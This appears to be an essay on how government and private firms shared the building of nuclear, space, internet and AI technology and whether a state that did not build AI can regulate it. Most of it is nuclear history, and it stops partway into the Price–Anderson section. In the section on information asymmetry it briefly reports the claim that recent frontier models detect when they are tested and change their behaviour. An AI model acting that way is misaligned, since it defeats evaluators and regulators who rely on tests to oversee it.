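# Government and private development of nuclear, space, internet and AI technology, and the state's capacity to regulate it

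## The claim about AI and the state, and the terms needed to test it

A strategic technology is one that governments treat as decisive for national power or security. Nuclear energy, spaceflight, the internet and artificial intelligence (AI) have all held that status in the United States at some time since 1939, and public agencies and private companies shared the work of inventing, building and running each one. How they divided that work matters for regulation, because an official who sets limits on a reactor or an AI model must know something about it, and that knowledge comes either from government staff or from the companies being regulated.

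Many officials and scholars now think that AI breaks with the older pattern. Ben Buchanan worked in the White House from 2021 to 2025 and became President Biden's special adviser on AI. In ChinaTalk's late 2025 interview *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he called AI a revolutionary technology that comes "almost exclusively" from the private sector, "probably the first one since the railroad". He said that with nuclear weapons and spaceflight, companies may have done the work, but "the government's cutting the check".

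Buchanan had given the journalist Ezra Klein a fuller version that March, in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025). He listed nuclear weapons, space, the early internet, the microprocessor, large-scale aviation, radar and satellite navigation as technologies that came from Defense Department money. Private firms did the inventing, he said, but the government's central role helped it understand the technology and shape where it went. With AI, the government has neither that understanding nor that capacity "by default". Taken literally, the point about the Defense Department is too strong, because the department dates from the late 1940s, after the first atomic bombs, and a civilian agency, NASA, paid for the Moon landings. But Buchanan did say "basically", and his reasoning does not depend on which agency paid.

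Buchanan and Collins (2025) made a more careful statement that autumn in *The AI Grand Bargain*. They grant that AI has roots in government-funded science and still benefits from it, but they call its scaling up essentially private. Nuclear weapons and spaceflight had no immediate commercial use, they argue, whereas the business case for AI was strong enough for investors to pay for projects on a scale that once needed public money. As a result, they expect officials to have to make hard decisions quickly about a technology of which government knows "worryingly little". They recommend much closer cooperation between the state and the AI companies. Collins had been a director for technology and national security on the National Security Council, and Buchanan discloses in the article that he advises Anthropic, one of those companies. Buchanan's role there is a reason to judge the recommendation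 separately from the analysis.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, by Eunji Emily Kim, a researcher on technology and international security, makes a similar argument by comparing AI with the internet. Kim (2026) argues that the American state kept some control over the internet's foundations even after companies moved in, because it had set the early network's research agenda and defined its protocols. AI companies built their own foundations with their own capital. She cites Stanford University's AI Index, which traced nearly 90 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024 to industry. That figure measures who released the models, not who paid for the ideas in them. More broadly, she argues that a government shut out of the foundations loses both its influence over the technology and its view of where the technology is going.

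### The argument in steps

Buchanan never lays his reasoning out as a chain of premises, and when he speaks of shaping a technology he means more than regulation, since a government also shapes what it buys. Applied to regulation, the argument goes like this:

1. The state built the earlier strategic technologies.
2. Building them gave the state an understanding of them.
3. That understanding gave the state the capacity to regulate them.
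4. The state did not build AI.
5. So the state lacks the capacity to regulate AI.

The conclusion follows only if we add the premise that building a technology is the only way for a state to understand it, or at least the only way that works well enough. Buchanan does not say this. His phrase "by default" leaves room for the government to gain understanding by other means, and much of his article with Collins is about such means: hiring technical staff, getting company leaders to explain their work to officials, and strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that began as the US AI Safety Institute.

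States have also regulated technologies they did not build. Kim's example is genetically modified crops. In the 1990s, she writes, governments ran no rival research programmes, but they decided which organisms could enter the food system, how to assess the risks, and who had to demonstrate safety beforehand. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), a preprint that compares six arrangements for governing AI, gives its top rating for accountability to the US Food and Drug Administration, which reviews medical devices made by others. By early 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI, and it can order recalls or withdraw an authorisation. However, the rating is one author's judgement, and most of those devices are narrow programs whose performance the agency's reviewers can still assess. They don't show whether the same method would work on a frontier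 model, meaning one of the most capable general AI models of its time.

The argument is also weak in moving from building a technology to understanding it. Kim observes that the AI companies do not fully understand their systems and work by enlarging a model, seeing what it can do, and adjusting. If that is right, a government laboratory that had built the same models would share some of the companies' ignorance. It would have seen unexpected results sooner, which would help a regulator somewhat, but it would not have had a complete theory of how the models worked.

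The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, argues in *The AGI Mythology* that under both Biden and Trump the US government acted as "chief enabler" of American AI firms, using investment and executive authority on their behalf and choosing not to regulate. If so, the absence of rules is poor evidence that the state cannot regulate, because a government that wants its companies to win a race may leave powers unused. To show incapacity, Buchanan needs a case in which officials tried to regulate and could not.

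### What "the state built it" can mean

Testing the argument requires comparing AI with earlier technologies. In an early study commissioned by the US intelligence community, the Belfer Center's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), Greg Allen and Taniel Chan compared AI with four earlier technologies that have military uses: nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology. They judged policy by how well it preserved American technological leadership, supported peaceful and commercial use, and mitigated catastrophic risk. They also profiled each technology by its destructive potential, cost, complexity, overlap between civil and military uses, and the difficulty of monitoring what others do with it. They thought AI might prove a worst case on that profile.

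These criteria suit Allen and Chan's question of how Washington should manage a dangerous technology. They are less useful for Buchanan's question because they leave out how much the state itself knows about the technology. A country can keep its technological lead while its officials understand little of the technology, which is roughly how Buchanan and Collins describe the United States today.

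"The state built it" combines at least five claims. The first is that the state paid, bearing the cost and the risk of failure. The second is that it owned the plant, the designs and the finished product, and the third is that it operated them from day to day. The fourth is that it understood the technology, meaning its employees could do the work or judge whether others had done it properly. The fifth is that it had command, meaning it could order the work to start, change or stop, and have the order obeyed.

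The answers can differ even within a single wartime factory. Buchanan and Collins mention the B-24 Liberator as an example of successful teamwork. Ford built this heavy bomber for the American government at Willow Run, Michigan, during the Second World War.

| Question | The B-24 at Willow Run |
|---|---|
| Who paid? | The federal government, for the factory and for the aircraft |
| Who owned? | A federal body, the Defense Plant Corporation, owned the factory; the Army owned the finished bombers |
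| Who operated? | Ford ran the factory; military crews flew the aircraft |
| Who understood? | Consolidated Aircraft, as the designer; Ford, on mass production; the Army's test engineers, on performance |
| Who could command? | The president, who under a law of 1940 could place compulsory orders and seize the plant of a firm that refused |

Under this arrangement, which Americans call government-owned, contractor-operated, the state owns a plant or laboratory and a company or university runs it under contract. The Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs, also relied on it. At Willow Run, the government provided the money, owned the plant and held command, but had at best a partial understanding of the work. No federal office could have replaced Ford's production engineers, and Ford itself had to send staff to Consolidated's works in San Diego to learn how the aircraft was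 assembled. The budget therefore can't show whether building gave the state understanding. Testing that premise requires examining who was on the government's payroll and what those people could do.

The same caution applies to AI, where the question of funding is the easiest to answer. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *The AI Balance of Power*, puts private investment in AI at more than $109 billion for 2024, and quotes OpenAI researchers who think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budgets of nearly every country. This evidence largely settles who pays for the current generation of models, but not whether a government could order a company to stop training one.

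Buchanan's own exception, the railway, depends on how "private" is defined. He calls it the last revolutionary technology to come from the private sector, and companies did own and operate the American lines. But the transcontinental railways had public finance from the start. The journalist Derek Thompson recounts that the project began as a wartime strategy to keep California in the Union, and that the government backed it with loans and land grants. The same test of "private" must apply to the railways and to AI. If public support disqualifies the railways, they are not a precedent, and AI is even more unusual than Buchanan says. If it does not, because private firms took the land and ran the business, then the public grants for early AI research, before the work moved to industry, should not count against his description of AI either.

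### What a regulator needs

Regulatory capacity is the combination of information, expertise, legal authority, money and independence that lets a regulator change what firms do. An agency that has a strong statute but does not affect how firms behave lacks this capacity.

American controls on exports of AI chips to China, which Buchanan helped to design, show how a state can be stronger in some of the five parts than in others. Expertise came from a small group of White House officials who arrived in 2021 already convinced that computing power would determine the progress of AI. They had the first controls in place in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Legal authority was broad, because the foreign direct product rule lets the United States restrict goods made abroad with American technology. Officials applied the rule to chips but preferred to negotiate with the Dutch and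 the Japanese over chipmaking machines. Information was less complete. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he would have liked the 2022 controls to use a measure of chip performance that the government adopted only in 2023. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, described listings that covered one Chinese factory but not another across the street, and a chart showing that exports of chipmaking equipment doubled after the controls began.

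The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces the controls, is also "chronically underfunded", in Buchanan's words. On independence, Buchanan and Collins report that the second Trump administration began to dismantle the controls after heavy lobbying by industry, and in July 2025 reversed its April decision to cut China off from newer chips. Buchanan is not a neutral source, since he regards the policy as a success, but that makes his list of its faults more believable.

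The chip controls count against the strict claim that a state must build a technology to be able to regulate it. Private companies designed and sold the chips, and the state still restricted the trade. Some of the state's errors were technical, but others came from limited enforcement or from politics, and a government chip laboratory would not have prevented those.

The government can also lose expertise quickly. Buchanan estimates that the Biden administration hired more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024 to build the government's AI capacity. He and Collins refer more narrowly to hundreds of AI experts, and add that many of the government's technical staff have since left or lost their jobs.

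### Knowing about a technology

Information asymmetry in regulation means that the regulated firm knows more about its product than the regulator does. Where the cause is ordinary secrecy, disclosure can fix it. Rost's example is COMPAS, a statistical program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Its maker treats the method as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court could not check it, so it let judges consult the program but required written warnings about its limits and forbade them to base a sentence on it. If the company disclosed the method, a reviewer with statistical training could assess it. Rost argues that frontier models are harder to assess because recent ones can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour, and that full access to a model's internal numbers and training records does not solve the problem. In such a case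 the company may understand its model little better than the regulator does, and a disclosure rule cannot supply the missing knowledge.

Even when a firm knows something, it may be unable to write it down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people gain by doing the work and that documents do not fully convey. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins (not Buchanan's co-author) studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from published descriptions alone; each needed contact with people who had already made one work. Ford's engineers in San Diego wanted the same kind of knowledge. A regulator can therefore have a full set of company reports and still miss what an experienced engineer would notice first. Tacit knowledge is probably the best reason to think that building mattered, because a state that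 employs builders gets their skill as well as their documents.

How much of that skill does a regulator need? Collins and his colleague Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss the work competently with those who do it. People acquire interactional expertise through long conversation with specialists. Collins had spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves. In a 2006 test, he and one of those physicists answered the same technical questions in writing, and most of the specialists who judged the answers could not tell which of the two was the physicist.

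A safety inspector may need only interactional expertise, but a government that means to design its own reactor or train its own model needs contributory expertise. Depending on the task, either kind can give a government in-house competence, meaning that its own employees have enough technical ability to do or judge the work themselves. Either can also make it an informed buyer, a customer able to specify, check and reject what a contractor delivers. The Army's test engineers made it an informed buyer to some extent in its dealings with Ford, although they could not have run Ford's assembly line. If interactional expertise is enough for regulation, the argument that the state must build in order to regulate is much weaker.

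But officials have to learn it from somebody, and where companies do all the work, only the companies have specialists to teach them. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests or adopt the views of those it regulates, often develops through years of such contact. Even without bribes or job offers, officials who learned everything they know about a product from its makers will tend to see its risks as the makers do. A state that builds the technology itself has a source of knowledge that the industry does not control. But it also acquires a stake in the technology's success, and its engineers may be no more willing than a company's to report that the technology is unsafe.

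## The atomic bomb, 1939–1954: government ownership, company operation

The atomic bomb fits Buchanan's claim best of the technologies on his list. The American government paid for it, owned it and decided when to use it. AI scholars also draw on it heavily. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that take lessons for AI from the nuclear field, and some politicians now want a Manhattan Project for AI. However, the wartime record is more mixed on who understood the technology than on who paid for it.

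### The wartime project

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible. Roosevelt set up a committee, which began by spending $6,000 on experiments at Columbia University. University scientists did most of the early work, from 1941 under contract to the Office of Scientific Research and Development, a federal agency run by the engineer Vannevar Bush. By 1942 the project needed factories, and the Army took it over. The Army named its organisation the Manhattan Engineer District and put it under Leslie Groves, an engineer officer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. When President Truman announced the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, he said the project had spent two billion dollars and employed 125,000 people at the peak of construction.

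Most of those people worked for companies or universities. The Army owned the main sites, but outside organisations ran them. Two plants separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, and a third made plutonium. These were the two materials that could fuel a bomb.

| Site | Task | Operator | Source of the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford, Washington | Making plutonium in reactors | DuPont | Physicists at the University of Chicago; DuPont for the engineering |
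| Y-12, Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Separating uranium-235 with magnets | Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak | Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley |
| K-25, Oak Ridge | Separating uranium-235 by gaseous diffusion | Union Carbide | Columbia University; Kellex, an engineering company |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing and building the bombs | University of California | The laboratory's own scientists |

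DuPont worked for its costs plus a fee of one dollar and gave up any claim to patents. Its directors remembered the accusations of profiteering that had followed the First World War. They wanted to leave the business after the war, and General Electric replaced DuPont at Hanford in 1946.

The knowledge was spread as widely as the work. Neither the Chicago physicists nor DuPont could have built a working plant at Hanford alone, and nobody in the Army could have replaced either. The physicists had calculated how many fuel tubes a reactor needed, but DuPont's engineers wanted a larger safety margin and added about 500 more, to the physicists' annoyance. In September 1944 the first reactor started up and then died down within hours, because the reaction was producing xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons. The operators overcame this by loading fuel into the extra tubes.

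Groves kept his Washington headquarters small and used advisers and a review committee to judge his contractors. James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, and Richard Tolman, a physicist from the California Institute of Technology, advised him on the science. In late 1942 a committee under Warren Lewis, a chemical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared the rival processes. But the members who worked with Lewis came from DuPont, which Groves wanted for the plutonium plant, so the government was relying on DuPont's staff to judge work that DuPont might take on.

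Money also made up for some of the Army's lack of technical judgement. Nobody knew which process would succeed, so Groves built plants for several at once and did not have to pick the right one in advance. He also let few people see beyond their own part of the project, which protected secrets and made his office one of the few places where people could see the whole. The Army's engineers had long experience in construction and could judge what they were buying, but for physics and chemical engineering the Army relied mostly on outside experts.

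### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept the wartime division of work but transferred the program from the Army to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The president appointed its five commissioners with the Senate's consent, and the agency took over the Manhattan District's plants, materials, patents and contracts.

Section 4 of the act made the AEC the only lawful owner of plants that produced "fissionable material". The term covered plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else that the AEC found able to release large amounts of energy through a chain reaction. Congress exempted only research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. Section 5 gave the AEC title to the material. A university could hold a sample but not own it, and the government had to compensate anyone who already owned some. Private parties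 could still own uranium ore, but once it was mined they needed a licence to sell or export more than a trivial amount.

The AEC could produce fissionable material itself or pay others to produce it in AEC-owned plants. A contractor had to accept frequent inspections by AEC employees, submit reports, follow the agency's safety and security rules, and get its permission before subcontracting. These terms made the government-owned, contractor-operated arrangement part of the law. Enforcing them required AEC inspectors who understood what they were inspecting.

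One purpose of the act was to establish a programme of federal research "to assure the Government of adequate scientific and technical accomplishment", and section 3 directed the AEC to do research in its own facilities as well as fund it elsewhere. This is close to the second premise of Buchanan's argument, that a state learns by building. But universities and companies ran the AEC's main laboratories, so even federal research was largely the work of people the government did not directly employ.

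The AEC's knowledge from building was also lopsided. *Atomic Shield*, an official history of the agency by Hewlett and Duncan, reports that physical scientists so dominated its research division and main advisory committee that the AEC soon saw the need for a separate division and committee for the life sciences. In the wartime programmes, biology had only supported industrial health and safety. Shields Warren, the first director of biology and medicine, took up his post only in October 1947. The organisation had learned how to make plutonium well before it gave the same attention to how radiation affects people, which is what a safety regulator most needs to know.

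Congress barred patents on inventions useful solely for making fissionable material or atomic weapons. It revoked existing patents of that kind, with compensation, and required inventors to report new discoveries to the AEC. Inventors could still hold patents on peaceful uses, but the AEC could declare such a patent "affected with the public interest" and let other licence holders use the invention for a royalty. Companies had little commercial reason to spend their own money on the field because they could not own the fuel or keep competitors from using their methods.

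Section 10 introduced "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. Such data was secret from the moment anyone produced it, inside government or out, until the AEC decided that publication would do no harm. Lawyers later called it "born secret" because, unlike ordinary government secrets, it did not need an official to classify it. The maximum penalty for passing it on with intent to injure the United States was death. Contractors had to promise that none of their people would see it until the FBI had investigated them and the AEC had approved them. Congress also forbade any exchange with other countries on industrial uses until it was satisfied that international safeguards worked, which shut out Britain and Canada, America's wartime partners.

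Congress set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, to oversee the AEC. The AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee could hire its own experts. A General Advisory Committee of nine civilians advised the AEC on science. A Military Liaison Committee could take an objection to the secretary of war or the secretary of the navy, either of whom could take it to the president.

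This law left the AEC with almost nobody to regulate. It could license a private use of atomic energy only after it had reported on the use's social, political, economic and international effects and Congress had had 90 days in session to consider the report. Otherwise it set safety standards for plants that it owned and paid contractors to run. An owner can order a contractor to change how it works, which is a stronger power than regulation. So the years before 1954 can't show whether a state that has learned by building can regulate firms it does not own. That test began in 1954, when Congress rewrote the act to let companies own reactors.

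### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

While Congress debated the bill, the State Department was considering how to stop other countries from building bombs. In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes gave the problem to a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, that included Bush, Conant and Groves. The committee turned to five consultants. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency, and J. Robert Oppenheimer had directed Los Alamos. The other three were company executives: Chester Barnard of New Jersey Bell Telephone, Charles Thomas of Monsanto and Harry Winne of General Electric. The consultants toured Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and in under eight weeks they wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

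The Acheson–Lilienthal Report began as an attempt to design an inspection system, but its board of consultants concluded unanimously that inspection could not work as the main safeguard. Peaceful and military programmes share most of their steps, and a reactor that supplies power can also make plutonium. If nations could run their own reactors and had only to promise not to make bombs, inspectors would have to determine what each nation intended to do with the plutonium.

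Barnard and colleagues also argued that the controlling agency had to understand each plant as fully as the people who ran it. Inspectors cannot search for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of, and a government planning to cheat will conceal exactly that kind of discovery. The separation plants at Oak Ridge were hard to hide because they were huge and used a great deal of power, but no law of nature requires separation plants to be so large or use so much power. An agency that only policed others would soon fail to recognise new dangers, whereas one that designed reactors and prospected for ore would be among the first to learn of them.

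The consultants also doubted that such a police force could attract able people. By one estimate, guarding a single diffusion plant under national control would take 300 inspectors. They would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists, probably including students, worked. The consultants thought this would offer inspectors a motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". They compared the likely recruits to the squads that had enforced Prohibition, and contrasted them with the young people joining the airlines because the business was growing.

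Their remedy was an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would do the dangerous work itself. They classed an activity as dangerous if it helped solve any of the main problems of making a bomb: finding the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in quantity, and turning either into a weapon. The Authority alone would mine uranium and thorium, run the large reactors and separation plants, and study atomic explosives. Nations and companies could use radioactive tracers and, under licence, operate research reactors. Later they could run power reactors on fuel leased from the Authority. This fuel would be "denatured", or mixed with a substance that spoiled it for bombs but left it usable in reactors. Because safe reactors depended on fuel from dangerous ones, the consultants expected about half of all atomic power to remain an international monopoly.

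The monopoly would make cheating easier to identify. If no nation could lawfully mine uranium, opening a mine would itself be an offence, and nobody would have to prove what the ore was for. The Authority's engineers would notice irregularities when they visited licensed reactors to give technical help. The Authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that a government that seized those on its own soil would face rivals with similar ones.

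Only part of this plan depends on the argument that building gives understanding. Barnard and colleagues need that argument for their claims about recruitment and about recognising new methods. But they saw national rivalry as the heart of the difficulty, and called their objections to inspection primarily political, social and organisational. A ban on national mines would be useful even to an agency with modest expertise, because whether a mine is banned depends on who owns it.

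The consultants' own forecasts suggest the limits of a builder's knowledge. They reported general agreement that the American lead would change profoundly within five to twenty years, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in three and a half. Their confidence in denaturing drew so many questions that within weeks, as the Department of State (1946) announced in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, Groves called together leading project scientists to study how much safety it offered. Denaturing works reasonably well for uranium, but plutonium is much harder to make unusable in bombs, and in 1962 the United States exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium. The consultants did expect the line between safe and dangerous work to move, and they wanted the Authority to do its own research partly so that it could redraw the line in time.

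The world later tried the kind of inspectorate they had rejected. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects national programmes but runs no power reactors or enrichment plants of its own. In the 1980s it missed Iraq's weapons programme. Its inspectors visited declared reactors at Tuwaitha while Iraqi engineers, partly on the same site, worked on separating uranium with magnets, as Tennessee Eastman had done at Oak Ridge. The method was forty years old and widely known, although most experts thought it obsolete. The inspectors had no practical way into undeclared buildings. After the Gulf War of 1991 the Security Council gave them much wider access, and they uncovered the programme within months, with help from specialists at national weapons laboratories. Barnard and colleagues were right that inspection needs people who know how such plants work. But an inspectorate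 can borrow them from governments that have built plants, and in Iraq legal access made the larger difference.

### The Baruch Plan

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal to the United Nations, which he did in June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority and added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed starting with a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, and introducing controls afterwards. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not proceed without Soviet support.

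Besides the veto, the order of the plan's steps was an obstacle. Barnard and colleagues had made control of raw materials the Authority's first job, so foreign geologists would be surveying the Soviet Union while the United States still had its bombs, its plants and most of its secrets. Acheson's committee calculated that the first disclosures might save a capable rival at most one year out of five. The consultants assured American readers, in a passage Soviet officials could also read, that the United States would still be in a favourable position if the effort collapsed halfway. Stalin had already ordered a full-scale bomb programme, and spies had supplied it with American designs.

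In November 1949, after the Soviet test, the *F.A.S. Newsletter* printed a draft in which some members of the Federation of American Scientists (1949) criticised the American delegation for a take-it-or-leave-it attitude. These members still thought the Acheson–Lilienthal proposals sound. The negotiations had failed over which country would give up what, and in which order, and the negotiators never reached the question of whether an agency that built reactors would detect cheating.

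### Custody, secrecy and the hydrogen bomb

The 1946 act gave the civilian AEC custody of the bombs. The AEC could make weapons only with the president's consent, renewed at least once a year, and the president could order it to deliver them to the armed forces. The AEC still had custody in October 1949, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the Joint Committee, said he was satisfied that the Air Force could get a bomb instantly if it had to deliver one. From Eisenhower's presidency onward, the military held nearly every weapon but still needed presidential authority to use one, according to President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

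Secrecy had a more lasting effect on who could question policy. Scientists could not get the facts without clearance, and once cleared they could not publish them. In December 1945 seven senior scientists, among them the wartime heads of the major laboratories, advised the Manhattan District to release a large body of scientific information promptly, even if no international control followed. They thought releasing further basic theory would eventually help national security as well. Barnard and colleagues, who had read this advice, understood the scientists' reason to be that prolonged secrecy would slow American science. The restricted-data rule kept such material secret unless the AEC chose to release it.

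After the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, the AEC asked its General Advisory Committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build the "Super", or hydrogen bomb. In this weapon an ordinary atomic bomb would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, whose members included Conant, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, and Oliver Buckley, the head of Bell Laboratories. The AEC again relied on part-time advisers from universities and companies, this time on the largest technical question it had yet faced.

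The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the hydrogen bomb a better than even chance of working within five years. It said that further study could not show whether a design worked, because that required building and exploding the essential parts. Adding cheap deuterium would make a working bomb more powerful, limited only by what a ship or aircraft could carry. None of the eight members present endorsed a high-priority programme. Six wanted the United States to renounce the bomb unconditionally because it might become "a weapon of genocide". Fermi and Rabi condemned it just as strongly but proposed inviting other nations to join in a pledge not to develop it, arguing that existing instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge. Both groups thought the existing stock of atomic bombs was enough for retaliation. The same report urged more work on atomic weapons for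 tactical use, so the members were not opposed to nuclear weapons in general.

The five commissioners then split. In the Atomic Energy Commission's memorandum *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), Sumner Pike, Henry Smyth and Lilienthal, by then the AEC's chairman, advised Truman against developing the weapon. Smyth doubted its military value and pointed out that a decision not to develop it would be easier to reverse than a decision to start at full speed. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control, and to develop the bomb if that failed and the military agreed. Dean argued that publicly renouncing the weapon would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and shake confidence in Western Europe.

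The commissioners also told Truman that a subcommittee of the Joint Committee had visited Berkeley and Los Alamos and come away enthusiastic for an immediate programme. Congress had given the Joint Committee access to the secrets, but the subcommittee had sought information at the laboratories where the project's keenest supporters worked. Few other people knew enough to offer a different view. The advisers and a majority of the commissioners wanted Truman to state the basic facts publicly, but he decided before any informed public debate could take place. On 31 January 1950 he announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue.

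Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, later concluded that the advisers had been basically correct (York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*). Their technical estimate held up, since the United States exploded a hydrogen device in November 1952, though it used a design that Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked out only in 1951. The majority were less accurate about the Soviet Union. They had thought it far from certain that the Soviets would have the weapon within a decade, but Soviet scientists tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1955. Nobody can know whether American restraint would have delayed the Soviet bomb.

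The president was entitled to reject this expert advice, because the choice was political as well as technical. But owning the laboratories and the plutonium did not give the government complete control, since it could not compel physicists to produce ideas. The Atomic Energy Commission warned Truman that an all-out programme would need the scientific community's support, and doubted that this support would come unless leading scientists accepted the policy.

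In 1954 the AEC withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the charges, though the commissioners based their final decision on his character and associations. Under the restricted-data rule, losing his clearance ended his work as a government adviser on nuclear weapons. It also gave the scientists who remained a reason to be careful about giving unwelcome advice.

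## Civilian nuclear power since 1954: an expert regulator with a dual mandate

When Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, the federal government knew more about reactors than any company did. The AEC owned nearly every reactor in the country. Most reactor engineers at General Electric and Westinghouse had learned the work in AEC laboratories that the companies ran under contract. If understanding a technology gives a state the capacity to regulate it, as Buchanan's argument requires, the AEC should have regulated reactors well.

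### The Atomic Energy Act of 1954

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own and run reactors under a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and gave them access to much of the secret technical data. The government continued to own the fuel until Congress changed the law in 1964. Few officials in 1954 thought the United States would need nuclear electricity soon. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, an official history, trace the Act mostly to the Cold War. Officials feared that the Soviet Union, or even Britain, would take the lead in civilian reactors, and that countries short of energy would then turn to Moscow.

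The AEC now had to make weapons, promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. When one agency must both promote an industry and regulate its safety, it has a dual mandate. The act favoured promotion. For plants licensed as demonstrations, which included nearly every power reactor before 1970, it required the AEC to impose only the minimum regulation needed to meet its obligations. Commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that the new industry would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

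The AEC also needed companies to pay for building nuclear plants. In January 1955 it offered those that would do so research in its laboratories, funding for some of their own research and a seven-year waiver of fuel charges. Democrats on Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought this too slow. Their 1956 bill to have the AEC build six pilot plants itself failed narrowly. After that, the AEC's leaders had a political stake in private reactor projects, because each one helped them show that their policy was working.

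A company needed two approvals. It first sent the AEC a preliminary safety analysis, and if the AEC found "reasonable assurance" that the plant would pose no undue risk at that site, it granted a construction permit. Once the company had built the plant and shown that it met the safety requirements, the AEC issued an operating licence. The AEC's staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of part-time outside experts, both reviewed each application. They judged case by case because designs differed widely and nobody knew enough to write general standards. This procedure let construction start while research continued, but the AEC made its final safety decision after the company had spent most of its money.

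### The Fermi permit

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The reactor, later known as Fermi 1, was a fast breeder cooled by liquid sodium and designed to make more nuclear fuel than it used. The AEC had some firsthand knowledge of the hazards, because the core of its own small breeder in Idaho had partly melted during an experiment two months earlier.

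The ACRS advised the AEC that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. The committee also doubted that the company could settle the open questions on its proposed schedule, and urged more experiments. Meanwhile Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, told Congress while defending his budget that he would attend the ground-breaking on 8 August. He mentioned it to show that private industry was making progress, although the AEC had not yet decided on the permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, disclosed the ACRS's doubts. The AEC then offered the Joint Committee the ACRS report only on condition that it stay confidential, and refused to give it to the governor of Michigan.

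On 2 August the commissioners voted three to one for a conditional permit, with Murray against. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that "we are doing something that we ordinarily would not do". He thought the questions would very probably be resolved, and that waiting for the answers might delay an important programme. The risk was defensible, since the company still had to prove its case before it could load fuel. But the commissioners' own experts had told them what was still unknown, and they gave more weight to the schedule.

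Several trade unions challenged the permit. In 1960 a federal appeals court set it aside, holding that a construction permit required the same safety findings as an operating licence. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that the Court could not assume the AEC would exceed its powers when it later decided whether the plant could operate. Justice William O. Douglas dissented, expecting that once a company had invested millions, momentum would favour the company and no agency would want to be responsible for a useless plant.

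In October 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the flow of sodium in Fermi 1, and two of its 103 fuel assemblies melted. No radiation escaped. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a report for a group that favours nuclear energy, argues that the accident never seriously tested the plant's layers of protection. That is a fair reply to the later claim that "we almost lost Detroit", but it does not show that the AEC had good grounds for confidence in 1956.

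After the dispute, the Joint Committee's staff considered dividing promotion and regulation between two agencies but advised against it, mainly because they thought good people would be hard to recruit for purely regulatory work. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had made much the same objection to an international inspectorate ten years earlier. Senator Clinton Anderson, the committee's chairman, instead proposed making the ACRS a statutory body, publishing its reports on licences and requiring a public hearing on every reactor application.

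### WASH-740 and the Price–Anderson Act

Anderson got his reforms through because the industry wanted insurance. Private insurers would cover each reactor for up to $60 million, more than they offered any other American industry, but executives thought a serious accident could cost far more. General Electric said that without a government scheme it would stop work on the Dresden plant in Illinois.

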